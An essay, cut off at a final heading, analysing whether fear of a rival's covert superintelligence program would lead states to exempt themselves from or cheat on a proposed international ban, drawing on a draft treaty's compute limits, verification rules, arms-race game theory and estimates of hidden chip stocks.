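# Fear of a Rival's Secret Superintelligence Program as a Reason to Exempt or Cheat on a Ban

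## What is the fear, and what is it used to justify?

A ban on superintelligence would be an international agreement that forbids states and companies from developing AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one, and members of the US Congress have announced a bill with the same aim. Both efforts face an objection familiar from negotiations over nuclear and chemical weapons, that one government might comply while its rival secretly builds what is banned.

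Suppose the United States and China have both signed the ban, declared their large data centers, and let each other's inspectors in. Then American analysts notice that a Chinese army base draws far more electricity than its barracks and workshops could use. The base might house a computer for weather forecasts, or several thousand AI chips that are training a forbidden model. Chinese officials reply that the base is secret, as they would whether or not they had anything to hide, and the American president has to decide how far to trust the innocent explanation.

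A state can recover from most treaty violations by a rival. If the rival hides fifty extra missiles, the state can build fifty of its own once it finds out. The fear is that a rival's superintelligence would leave no time to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whatever they do. If the chips on the army base could provide that lead, the United States would learn of the violation too late to respond. Whether superintelligence would give anyone such a lead is disputed, but leaders can fear it without settling that question.

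The obvious precaution against a secret Chinese program is a hidden American one. But Chinese analysts watch American bases too, and they would then see exactly what they had feared. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants domination. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the standard treatment, that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell the means of attack from the means of defense. AI chips make that distinction hard, since the chips that run an existing chatbot can also train a new model. And a belief that whoever finishes first wins everything has much the same effect as an advantage for the attacker.

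### What a frightened government might do

A state that fears a rival's secret program may refuse to join the ban, or join only if its armed forces are exempt. It reasons that it can put little trust in the rival's promise, so it should stay free to build superintelligence itself. A military exemption can be almost the same as a refusal if the exempt laboratories may do everything the ban forbids to everyone else.

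Another response is to sign the ban and cheat, keeping a secret program as insurance against the rival's. Distrust of the rival isn't enough to make this work. The program also has to stay hidden, succeed before the rival's does, and produce something the government can control. If the program is discovered, it will confirm the rival's suspicions.

A government can also keep a reserve program of chips, staff and know-how so that it can resume development quickly if the ban collapses. The program is lawful, and the government may declare it, but to a rival it looks a lot like a head start.

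A fear strong enough to justify one of these policies may be too weak to justify another. A ten percent chance that the ban fails might be a good reason to keep some engineers employed but not to violate a treaty. How well exemptions and reserves would work depends on the terms of the ban.

### What a ban would contain

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It leaves open what inspectors would count and where they would look. The most detailed answer so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary from researchers at the Machine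 Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The researchers call the treaty's numbers best guesses.

Their legal definition of superintelligence is an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that in advance, so the working rules limit the computing used in training, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

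| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand, uses only techniques on a whitelist and waits for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for instance for medical technology |
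| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Any unauthorized run over these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty's upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, would have exceeded it fourfold, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft also requires states to register hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents", worth about $500,000 in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility. States have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where they exist, and must update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice.

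Scher and colleagues base the figure of 16 H100s on how long training would take. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in a low-precision number format, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, and their arithmetic is correct. At the same rate, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would cross the forbidden line of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. If the builders used 2025 methods, the resulting model would still be weaker than the best models of that year, and far short of superintelligence.

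However, the draft's commentary cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips. This research is harder to police than hardware because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it.

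Inspectors would check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they cannot get enough assurance, the chips stay off. To protect military secrecy, the draft relies more on automated checks at military and intelligence sites and gives foreigners less physical access, but it does not exempt these sites from verification.

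Its treatment of reserves is more mixed. States keep their existing chips and go on running existing models on them, so a party with large data centers already has much of a reserve program. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this leaves too short a breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to break out and its success. They prefer monitoring the chips to destroying them, and would let the treaty's governing council cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving.

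Under these rules, the American president could ask for a challenge inspection of the army base, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. But an inspection takes consensus on the governing council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so the Chinese member could block it. The president could then turn to his own intelligence services and any whistleblower who came forward, and he would have a right to respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, with sabotage or force. The drafters know that this may not calm everyone. They expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they foresee leaders "weighing the risk of a covert project" against the risk of tearing up the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They think the temptation to cheat rests on an illusion, because no one would win a race to superintelligence.

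### Who voices the fear

American politicians voiced this fear repeatedly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development. On September 10 Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots," as quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on September 13 that with hasty regulation the country "will lose the race to China." The next day President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

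El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports at more length the argument Cruz gave with his remark. He said most technology leaders put the United States about six months ahead of China. He argued that if Washington shut its industry down, China would catch up in those six months and then pull far ahead, and Americans would lack the tools to defend themselves.

Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and they conclude that a halt has to bind every country. Cruz's argument therefore counts against the United States stopping alone but has little bearing on a ban that China also keeps. Using it against a ban requires the further claim that China would sign and then cheat, or that inspectors could never show that it had not, and the September statements mostly omit this claim.

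Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, took the other side. He is preparing a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders and wants to pair an American pause on the most advanced systems with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China," according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. He also disputes that China would race past, arguing that an American pause would slow Chinese developers too because they train their models on American ones. His argument may weaken Cruz's forecast, but it does not show that China would stay behind for long.

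Beijing is suspicious too. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees calls for a slowdown as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance." Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who said that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to both aim to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, so it is better evidence of a line that Beijing is willing to circulate than of what Chinese planners privately believe. Still, the suspicion has some basis. In his own appeal, Amodei asked the United States and its partners to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could go slower. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a proposal to keep China in second place.

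Even so, Chinese leaders publicly describe AI as dangerous. Xi Jinping warned in June 2026 of a "loss of control," and in July he called on countries to keep AI under human control. Each government can take the danger seriously and still distrust the other's proposals for addressing it.

### Where the talks stand

The two governments are talking about AI, though not about a ban. The Trump administration now calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence," or SI, so its statements about SI usually concern ordinary AI policy rather than the superintelligence that a ban would forbid.

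At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

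The leaders met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. In the closest Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

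The Shenzhen summit did not soften the rivalry. When Bessent announced the understanding in an interview, he said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead," and on the same day Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). At the summit, Trump had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their treaty. The first includes joint declarations by heads of state, the second secure communication channels, and the third negotiations between the two powers over limits on training. The ban takes effect in the fourth. The talks have reached parts of the first two stages, but neither inspections nor limits are under discussion. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The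 Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Xi planned to attend the December G20 summit in Florida, where he and Trump would meet for the fourth time in 2026.

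## Does a small chance that the rival cheats make compliance irrational?

Suppose the American president thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the Chinese army base is not hiding a superintelligence program. According to the objection, he should still start his own because of the 5 percent chance that it is.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each is more afraid that the other will get it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view among critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, who hold that a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

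### The argument

In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. A state that alone builds superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its rivals suffer an enormous and permanent loss.
2. No treaty can bring the chance that a rival is running a covert program down to zero.
3. A state that complies may discover the program too late to respond.
4. A state that advances, meaning that it works on superintelligence itself, can largely prevent the loss.
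5. If the rival turns out to be honest, the state has given up little by advancing, compared with what it stood to lose if the rival was cheating.
6. A rational state weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the course with the better average result.

Therefore a rational state advances, even if the chance that its rival is cheating is small.

The argument applies as long as the president admits that he might be wrong about the base, even if he does not think badly of the Chinese government.

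To see how small the chance can be, we can give each possible outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more the state likes that outcome.

| | Rival complies | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | C | S |
| **State advances** | T | R |

Let q be the chance that the rival cheats. On average, complying is worth qS + (1 − q)C and advancing is worth qR + (1 − q)T. So advancing pays when

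q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − C) > 0.

R − S is how much better off the state is with its own program than without one if the rival also has a program. T − C is how much the state gains by running a program while the rival complies, and it is negative if the state would rather see the ban kept.

### Two different games

If T is above C and R is above S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the sum is positive for every q, including zero. A government with these preferences would break the ban even if it knew that China was complying. It may talk about a secret Chinese program, but the probability that one exists doesn't affect its decision. Better inspections would not persuade it to comply, because it isn't acting out of fear.

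If C is above T while R is still above S, the game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could slip away and catch a hare alone. Jervis used it to analyze the security dilemma. The state now prefers to keep the ban if its rival does, and advancing pays only when

q > (C − T) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

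American officials have made remarks that fit each game. Treasury Secretary Bessent's "We must stay ahead" sounds like a preference for T over C. Senator Cruz's warning that Americans would lack the tools to defend themselves is about how bad S would be. Remarks like these are weak evidence of what a government would do with a treaty in front of it. But anyone who says "we would comply if only we could trust them" has described a stag hunt, and in a stag hunt the size of the chance matters. (Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is such a game, which they call a trust dilemma, because of the dangers that come with building it.)

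Suppose C = 10, T = 8 and R = 4. If S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 4), or one third, so the president should comply at his current suspicion of 5 percent, and even at 30 percent. If S = −100, the threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 104), or about 1.9 percent, so at 5 percent he should advance.

A small chance that the rival cheats makes compliance irrational only if being overtaken would be a huge loss. With S = −100, being overtaken is about 18 times as bad as an open race, with both measured against a kept ban. For a one-in-a-thousand chance to be enough, S would have to be about −2,000.

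### How much would racing prevent?

Many people think the loss would be huge, including some who oppose racing. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the race for AI supremacy misguided but warns that second place "could mean annihilation, should a war break out." That warning is conditional on war, whereas S is an average over everything a rival might do with its lead. If the rival would inflict the loss of 100 in one case out of ten and otherwise leave the state at 0, then S is −10 and the threshold rises to 12.5 percent.

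A huge loss isn't sufficient either, because the threshold depends on R − S, the part of the loss that the state's own program would prevent. Setting R at 4 assumes the program removes the danger completely, but a state can race and lose. Suppose its program averts the loss only some of the time, and otherwise the state ends up at −100, just as if it had complied.

| Chance that the state's program averts the loss | Threshold for q |
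|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 66% |

Roussel and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. In it, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can either race or pause to work on safety. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, its choice and how predictable the technology is. When the technology is fairly predictable, a state has a 50 percent chance of winning if it and an equal rival both race, but an 18 percent chance if it pauses while the rival races. A weaker state with a 10 percent chance when both race has a 2.4 percent chance if only it pauses, so racing adds less than eight percentage points.

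In this model, a state that pauses can still win, which is odd for a state that is keeping a ban. If a complying state instead has no chance of winning, racing adds 50 points for the equal state and 10 for the weak one. With S = −100, the equal state's threshold is about 4 to 6 percent and the weak state's is about 16 to 20 percent, depending on which of the two assumptions we use.

I would not rely on the exact figures, since the probabilities come from an assumed curve and not from data about AI, but the pattern is more useful. The fact that racing might fail greatly strengthens the case for compliance if a state is far behind its rival, but adds little if the two are level, as long as the loss really is that large. A secret program small enough to escape inspectors could easily be far behind, unless the rival's is just as small.

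If racing still leaves some chance of losing one's country, then counting that loss as infinite makes the expected loss infinite whether one races or complies. Comparing the two options then gives no answer, so calling the loss infinite doesn't show that any chance of it, however small, justifies racing.

The example's value of 2 for C − T is also questionable, because it implies that a state loses almost nothing by advancing while its rival complies. Anything that makes advancing alone more dangerous, such as an AI that its builders cannot control, widens this gap. If the gap is 20 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 1.9 percent to 16 percent, even if the state's program would certainly have averted the loss.

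### How a small suspicion can spread

The formula treats q as a fixed number, but the rival's choice depends partly on what it suspects about us. The objection's best formal support comes from this dependence. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a tiny chance of facing an aggressive government can lead two peaceful governments to arm for certain.

In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds loses d. Building costs c, and being the only one to have the weapon is worth μ. In the notation above, C = 0, T = μ − c, R = −c and S = −d, and the threshold becomes (c − μ) / (d − μ).

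Each government knows its own cost c but not its rival's. Besides money, c reflects any moral objections a leader has to the weapon and any other uses for the budget. The rival very likely has a c above μ, in which case it would prefer that nobody built. There is a small chance that its c is below μ, which would make it a hawk that builds regardless of what it expects the other side to do.

Let d be 100 and μ be 1, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. Then 2 percent of possible governments are hawks, and the reasoning runs as follows:

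1. Hawks build, so every government faces at least a 2 percent chance that its rival will build.
2. A government with a cost of 2.5 is not a hawk, but its threshold is only 1.5 percent, so it builds too. The same goes for every government with a cost below about 3, and the share that builds rises to 6 percent.
3. Every government can work this out, so it now expects its rival to build with a probability of 6 percent. That is enough to make governments with costs up to about 7 build, and the share rises to 14 percent.
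4. Repeating the step takes the share to 29 percent, then to 60 percent, and then to everyone.

The most reluctant government, with a cost of 50, would have built only if it saw nearly even odds that its rival was building. It ends up building for certain, although it has learned nothing bad about its rival. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the game's only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given what the other does. Yet every government in the model, including the hawks, would have been better off if neither side had built.

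If the same logic governs a ban, the president's 5 percent is too low. He may be right that only 5 percent of possible Chinese governments would want superintelligence regardless of what he does, but the chance that China is building it could be much higher, because China has to worry that he is building it too.

### What the spiral needs

The chain of suspicion works only if each step brings in enough new governments to set off the next. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the share of governments with a cost of c or less, then F(c) × d must be at least c at every level of cost. An even spread of costs meets this condition. But suppose that 2 percent of governments are hawks and nearly all the others have a cost above 20. Those others build only if they see at least a 19 percent chance that their rival is armed. A 2 percent chance of facing a hawk is too low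 to make them build, so the chain stops at once.

The spiral also starts only if both governments' preferences are uncertain. And each government has to become keener to build as it grows more certain that its rival will, which isn't always the case. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, uses a bargaining model in which aggression encourages aggression when striking first brings a large advantage and conflict does little damage, but otherwise discourages it.

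The 2004 model's most important assumption for superintelligence is that racing works. In the model, a government that builds is always at least as strong as its rival, so building removes the whole loss d.

Baliga and Sjöström relax this in *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011) by adding governments whose costs are so high that they would stay unarmed even against an armed rival. They found that these committed doves halt the spiral partway. A weapon that only partly protects its owner has the same effect as adding doves. Suppose that building averts 40 of the 100 points of loss. Governments with costs above 40 will then never build, and by the 2011 formula the share that builds settles at about 9 percent. If building averts 50 points or more, everyone builds, as before. The chance that racing fails had little effect on the threshold for two equal states, but it can decide whether suspicion spreads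 at all. Still, it would be unwise to rely on this, because nobody could estimate the protective value of a superintelligence program precisely enough to tell whether 9 percent of governments would build or all of them.

### Can talks stop it?

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talks work even without enforcement. This is surprising because every government, hawkish or not, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to call itself peaceful.

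Before choosing whether to build, each government announces that it is either a dove or a hawk. The most reluctant governments say "dove" and mean it. The toughest, including all the real hawks, also say "dove," because they hope to arm against a rival that trusts them. Hitler did something like this when he signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935. Governments in between say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side's choice, and this message makes both sides' choices predictable. If both say "hawk," neither builds, since each has shown that it isn't one of the toughest. If only one does, both build.

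When two governments both say "dove," each knows that the other is not in between the reluctant and the toughest governments. Suspicion would have spread through those in-between governments next, so ruling them out stops it. A reluctant government will then risk staying unarmed, provided that the toughest governments are rare. As the share of real hawks approaches zero, the chance of an arms race drops from certainty to almost nothing.

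Hawks have to be very rare for talks to work reliably, though. In the example with 2 percent hawks, the equations for this equilibrium give a 58 percent chance that neither side builds. With 0.2 percent hawks, the chance is 84 percent. Both are far better than a certain arms race, but with 2 percent hawks talks still fail about two times in five. In about one case in eight, a government that kept its word ends up unarmed against one that did not, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no kind of cheap talk can rule this out. The two sides could also end up in a different equilibrium, where peace comes only about half the time, or in one where they ignore each other's messages.

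Communication can also make conflict more likely when it comes from an extremist. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström let a known extremist in one country make a public statement before the leaders choose whether to arm. He speaks out only if his own leader is wavering and a provocation would push that leader to arm. The rival understands this and arms, so the leader arms too. If the extremist keeps quiet, the rival suspects that the leader was already aggressive enough to arm without provocation. Either way, war or an arms race becomes more likely than if the extremist did not exist.

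Talks help in these models because μ, the gain from arming alone, is small. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the advantage of moving first is large, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, where talking achieves nothing. This makes it hard to use their result as an argument for racing to superintelligence. If governments want the dominance that superintelligence might bring, they will race at any q, and the spiral of suspicion makes no difference. If they only fear a rival gaining it, the spiral is a real danger, but in these models talks might reduce it.

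*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013) gives less reason for hope about talks. In its model, two states are unsure about the technology, not each other's motives. The technology may favor the attacker, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, or the defender, which makes it a stag hunt, and each state receives a slightly inaccurate report about which it favors. A state whose report clearly indicates a prisoner's dilemma arms. A state with a slightly more favorable report fears that its rival's is worse, so it arms too, and the same reasoning extends to still more favorable reports. Both states may know that they are in a stag hunt, and each may know that the other knows it, but they still arm because doubt remains at some further level of "I know that you know."

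In the versions of their model with evenly spread errors, this happens whenever C − T is smaller than R − S, which means the threshold for q is below one half. Both numerical examples above meet that condition, even the one with a threshold of one third. Talks don't reliably help either. If only one side may speak, no finite set of messages changes the outcome. If both may speak but each has only two messages to choose from, Acharya and Ramsay prove that talks fail when C − T is small enough. Their proof covers the example with S = −100 but leaves the one with S = 0 open.

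This model seems to me the more worrying one for a ban on superintelligence. Washington and Beijing may doubt each other's motives, but each must also guess whether the first to build superintelligence could dominate the other, and what its rival has concluded about that. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the outbreak of the First World War but not that of the Second, and they show that cooperation becomes possible again when C − T is large enough compared with R − S. They also studied only talk that costs nothing, and they suspect that costly signals would often work. Letting a rival's inspectors into one's data centers would be such a signal, because it is much riskier for a government with something to hide than for an honest one.

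## What does a state lose if it complies and the rival cheats?

In the last section's example, the president's decision at a suspicion of 5 percent depended on S, the payoff of a state that complies while its rival cheats. He should advance if S is −100 but comply if S is 0. A hidden program leads to a loss of 100 only if it gets far ahead before anyone responds, the lead is big enough for the rival to dominate, and the rival chooses to do so.

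Suppose the president thinks each step has a 50 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, and expects a payoff of 0 if any step fails. The chance of the loss is then one in eight, S is −12.5 and the threshold is about 11 percent, so he should comply. If he puts each step at 80 percent instead, the chance of the loss is about one in two and the threshold is 3.5 percent, so he should build. Well-informed people could hold either set of estimates today.

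### Why the first builder might dominate

Bostrom's argument that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage rested largely on timing. If AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one has started that transition. If it takes years, several projects may go through it at the same time. He expected the finished system to be good at research, hacking, persuasion, strategy and making money, so its owner would not need any particular weapon to win.

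A ban makes a fast takeoff less necessary for one state to pull far ahead. In Bostrom's account, a slow takeoff produces no single winner because rivals keep working. Under a ban, the complying state has stopped, so a secret program could open a large lead even if it took years, as long as nobody found it.

Some AI developers treat it as settled that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage," as Anthropic put it in a document arguing for controls on chip exports. The claim helped Anthropic's case for the controls. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are more doubtful, because they define such an advantage as one that also lasts indefinitely, and they say it is not at all clear that AI could provide one.

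A rival that cheats would gain its broadest advantage from faster research. If AI researchers made a century of technological progress in five years, a state with a six-month lead would be about ten years ahead in technology. It could design weapons and defenses that its rival did not understand. But these would still have to be tested and manufactured, and soldiers would have to learn to use them. OpenAI suggests that the closest historical parallel may be the early Cold War, when a range of new technologies changed the security order over decades of work. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or building its own bomb.

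Cyber operations could work sooner because software needs no factory. An AI that found flaws faster than defenders could repair them might shut down another state's power grid, communications and data centers, and even stop its AI program. But the damage might not last, because engineers can restore systems and disconnect the most important ones. The attacked state would also still have its armed forces.

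An economic lead takes longer to build but is harder to reverse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year while China's grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and Alexander thinks America could easily crush its rival. Growth like that would be far beyond anything in history. It would also expose a cheat who relied on it long before it won, because a country cannot multiply its factories and power plants without other governments noticing.

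### Would nuclear weapons still deter the winner?

The United States and China could each destroy much of the other with nuclear weapons, whichever has the better AI. To dominate a nuclear power, the state with the better AI has to remove that threat. According to Patell and Guest, this means reducing the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level.

To prevent retaliation, a first strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and an attacker destroys 99 percent of them before launch. Six are left, and each could destroy the center of a city. To stop those too, the attacker would have to find missile submarines and mobile launchers at nearly the same moment, cut the links between leaders and their forces, and intercept almost every missile that was still launched. It could never rehearse the whole operation against the real target, so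 its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an AI's prediction that it would work.

For these reasons, several writers expect deterrence to survive. Patell and Guest cite three studies on the technical obstacles, including a forthcoming one by Coates, which concludes that a country with sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, as part of their case against racing. But they recognize that deterrence might not last as technology advances. A superintelligence with several years to work on missile defense and submarine detection might meet conditions that nobody can meet now.

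Deterrence also protects against only part of the loss. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion that would end its existence, but less credibly for a lost export market or a rival's persuasive messages to its voters. A state with a secure arsenal might therefore survive a rival's superintelligence and still lose most of the disputes it cares about. If we score that outcome at −20, the threshold in the president's example is 7.7 percent, so a 5 percent suspicion no longer justifies a program of his own.

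Patell and Guest argue that a leader who fears that the United States will gain a decisive advantage might start a war to prevent it, whether or not such an advantage is possible. The dispute over nuclear deterrence is therefore more useful for deciding what a state should do than for predicting what its rival will do.

### What if the winner held back?

A rival able to destroy a country might leave it alone. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries in advance that it would leave them alone, so that they would not attack to stop it from gaining that ability. They use "trampling" for the worst case, in which a state uses its advantage to end another country's existence as an independent state. Restraint is a strategy of not trampling even when it would be easy.

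The problem is a signaling game. A government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival has to judge from what it says and does. As in Baliga and Sjöström's models, even an aggressive government wants to look peaceful. A signal is informative if a restrained government would send it and an aggressive one would not.

Governments often make signals believable by spending money on them. Mobilizing troops in a crisis is expensive, so it shows that a government cares about the outcome. This is a poor way to signal restraint, because spending money now is as expensive for a peaceful government as for an aggressive one, and the aggressive one has more to gain if its rival believes it. It can spend the money, wait until it has superintelligence, and then attack.

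A promise that carries a penalty for breaking it looks better, since a government that shows restraint never incurs the penalty. International relations scholars call this tying hands. A president might stake his own and his country's reputation by announcing publicly that the United States will respect other countries' sovereignty. But the penalty has to exceed what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation is a large enough penalty when the gain is lasting dominance. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power afterwards.

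They identify two further obstacles. The first is the power shift problem: a sum of money that seems large today may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. The second is the type shift problem: the government that makes a promise may not be the one that has to keep it, because elections replace leaders and holding power changes them. They show formally that the type shift problem can make a signal fail even if it would have been convincing from a government whose intentions were certain not to change.

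It would be more reliable to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. They consider several measures, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities, and changing who controls the systems inside the government. Some of their stronger ideas depend on technology that does not exist.

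Patell and Guest conclude that a US promise of restraint is very hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get the new capabilities, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might do it. The task is easier if adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would want to use one against them. The promise then only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war. It also need not last forever if they expect to catch up.

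They wrote about an American program that other countries know about. A secret program is a harder case, because a government cannot promise restraint with a superintelligence it denies building. If it reveals the program to make the promise, it admits it has just broken a treaty on the same subject. The complying state can still hope that the cheat only wanted insurance, which may often be true, but it would have little evidence besides the cheat's past conduct.

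### How fast could a hidden program move?

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to imagine an agreement that survives cheating. The project presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a managed slowdown rather than a ban, but the honest side faces the same question as under a ban about what the other is hiding.

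Almost all AI chips go to data centers that both sides can inspect. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself in his essay. He reports the project's estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a program using the untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

The hidden Chinese program in the scenario is smaller than that. It has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. This is toward the low end of the project's range. Its supplement on covert programs estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. On a stock of 200 million, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The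 supplement's median was about 1.5 million, three times the scenario's figure, before any allowance for the chance of detection. All these numbers assume competent American enforcement and a Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal. The forecasters disagreed with one another and remain quite uncertain.

Half a million chips could plausibly go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. These figures measure how many chips can escape a seller's records, not how many could stay hidden under a ban, since smuggled chips might be easy to find once inspectors can look for them.

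A hidden program with 500,000 H100s would be enormous in absolute terms. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty, it would pass the treaty's prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 34 minutes. Plan A makes such a program look weak by comparing it with 200 million chips in 2029. If a ban took effect sooner, when the world had fewer chips, the same hidden stock would be a much larger share of the total.

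The decade also depends on keeping better algorithms from the hidden program. In the scenario, both countries advance mainly by adding chips and restrict research on algorithms, because algorithms, unlike data centers, can leak to a secret laboratory. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter asked what would happen if someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. If both governments knew the method, each could run many superintelligences without the other's knowledge. A head start in declared chips would then give very little advantage.

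Getting rid of most of the world's chips would not clearly help a state that complies. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter little in a world with 200 million, but it might be the largest computer left in a world that had dismantled its chip factories. However, its owner would have fewer data centers and robots to take over, and would have to build an industry where others could see it before it could dominate anyone.

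### Catching a rival that has stopped

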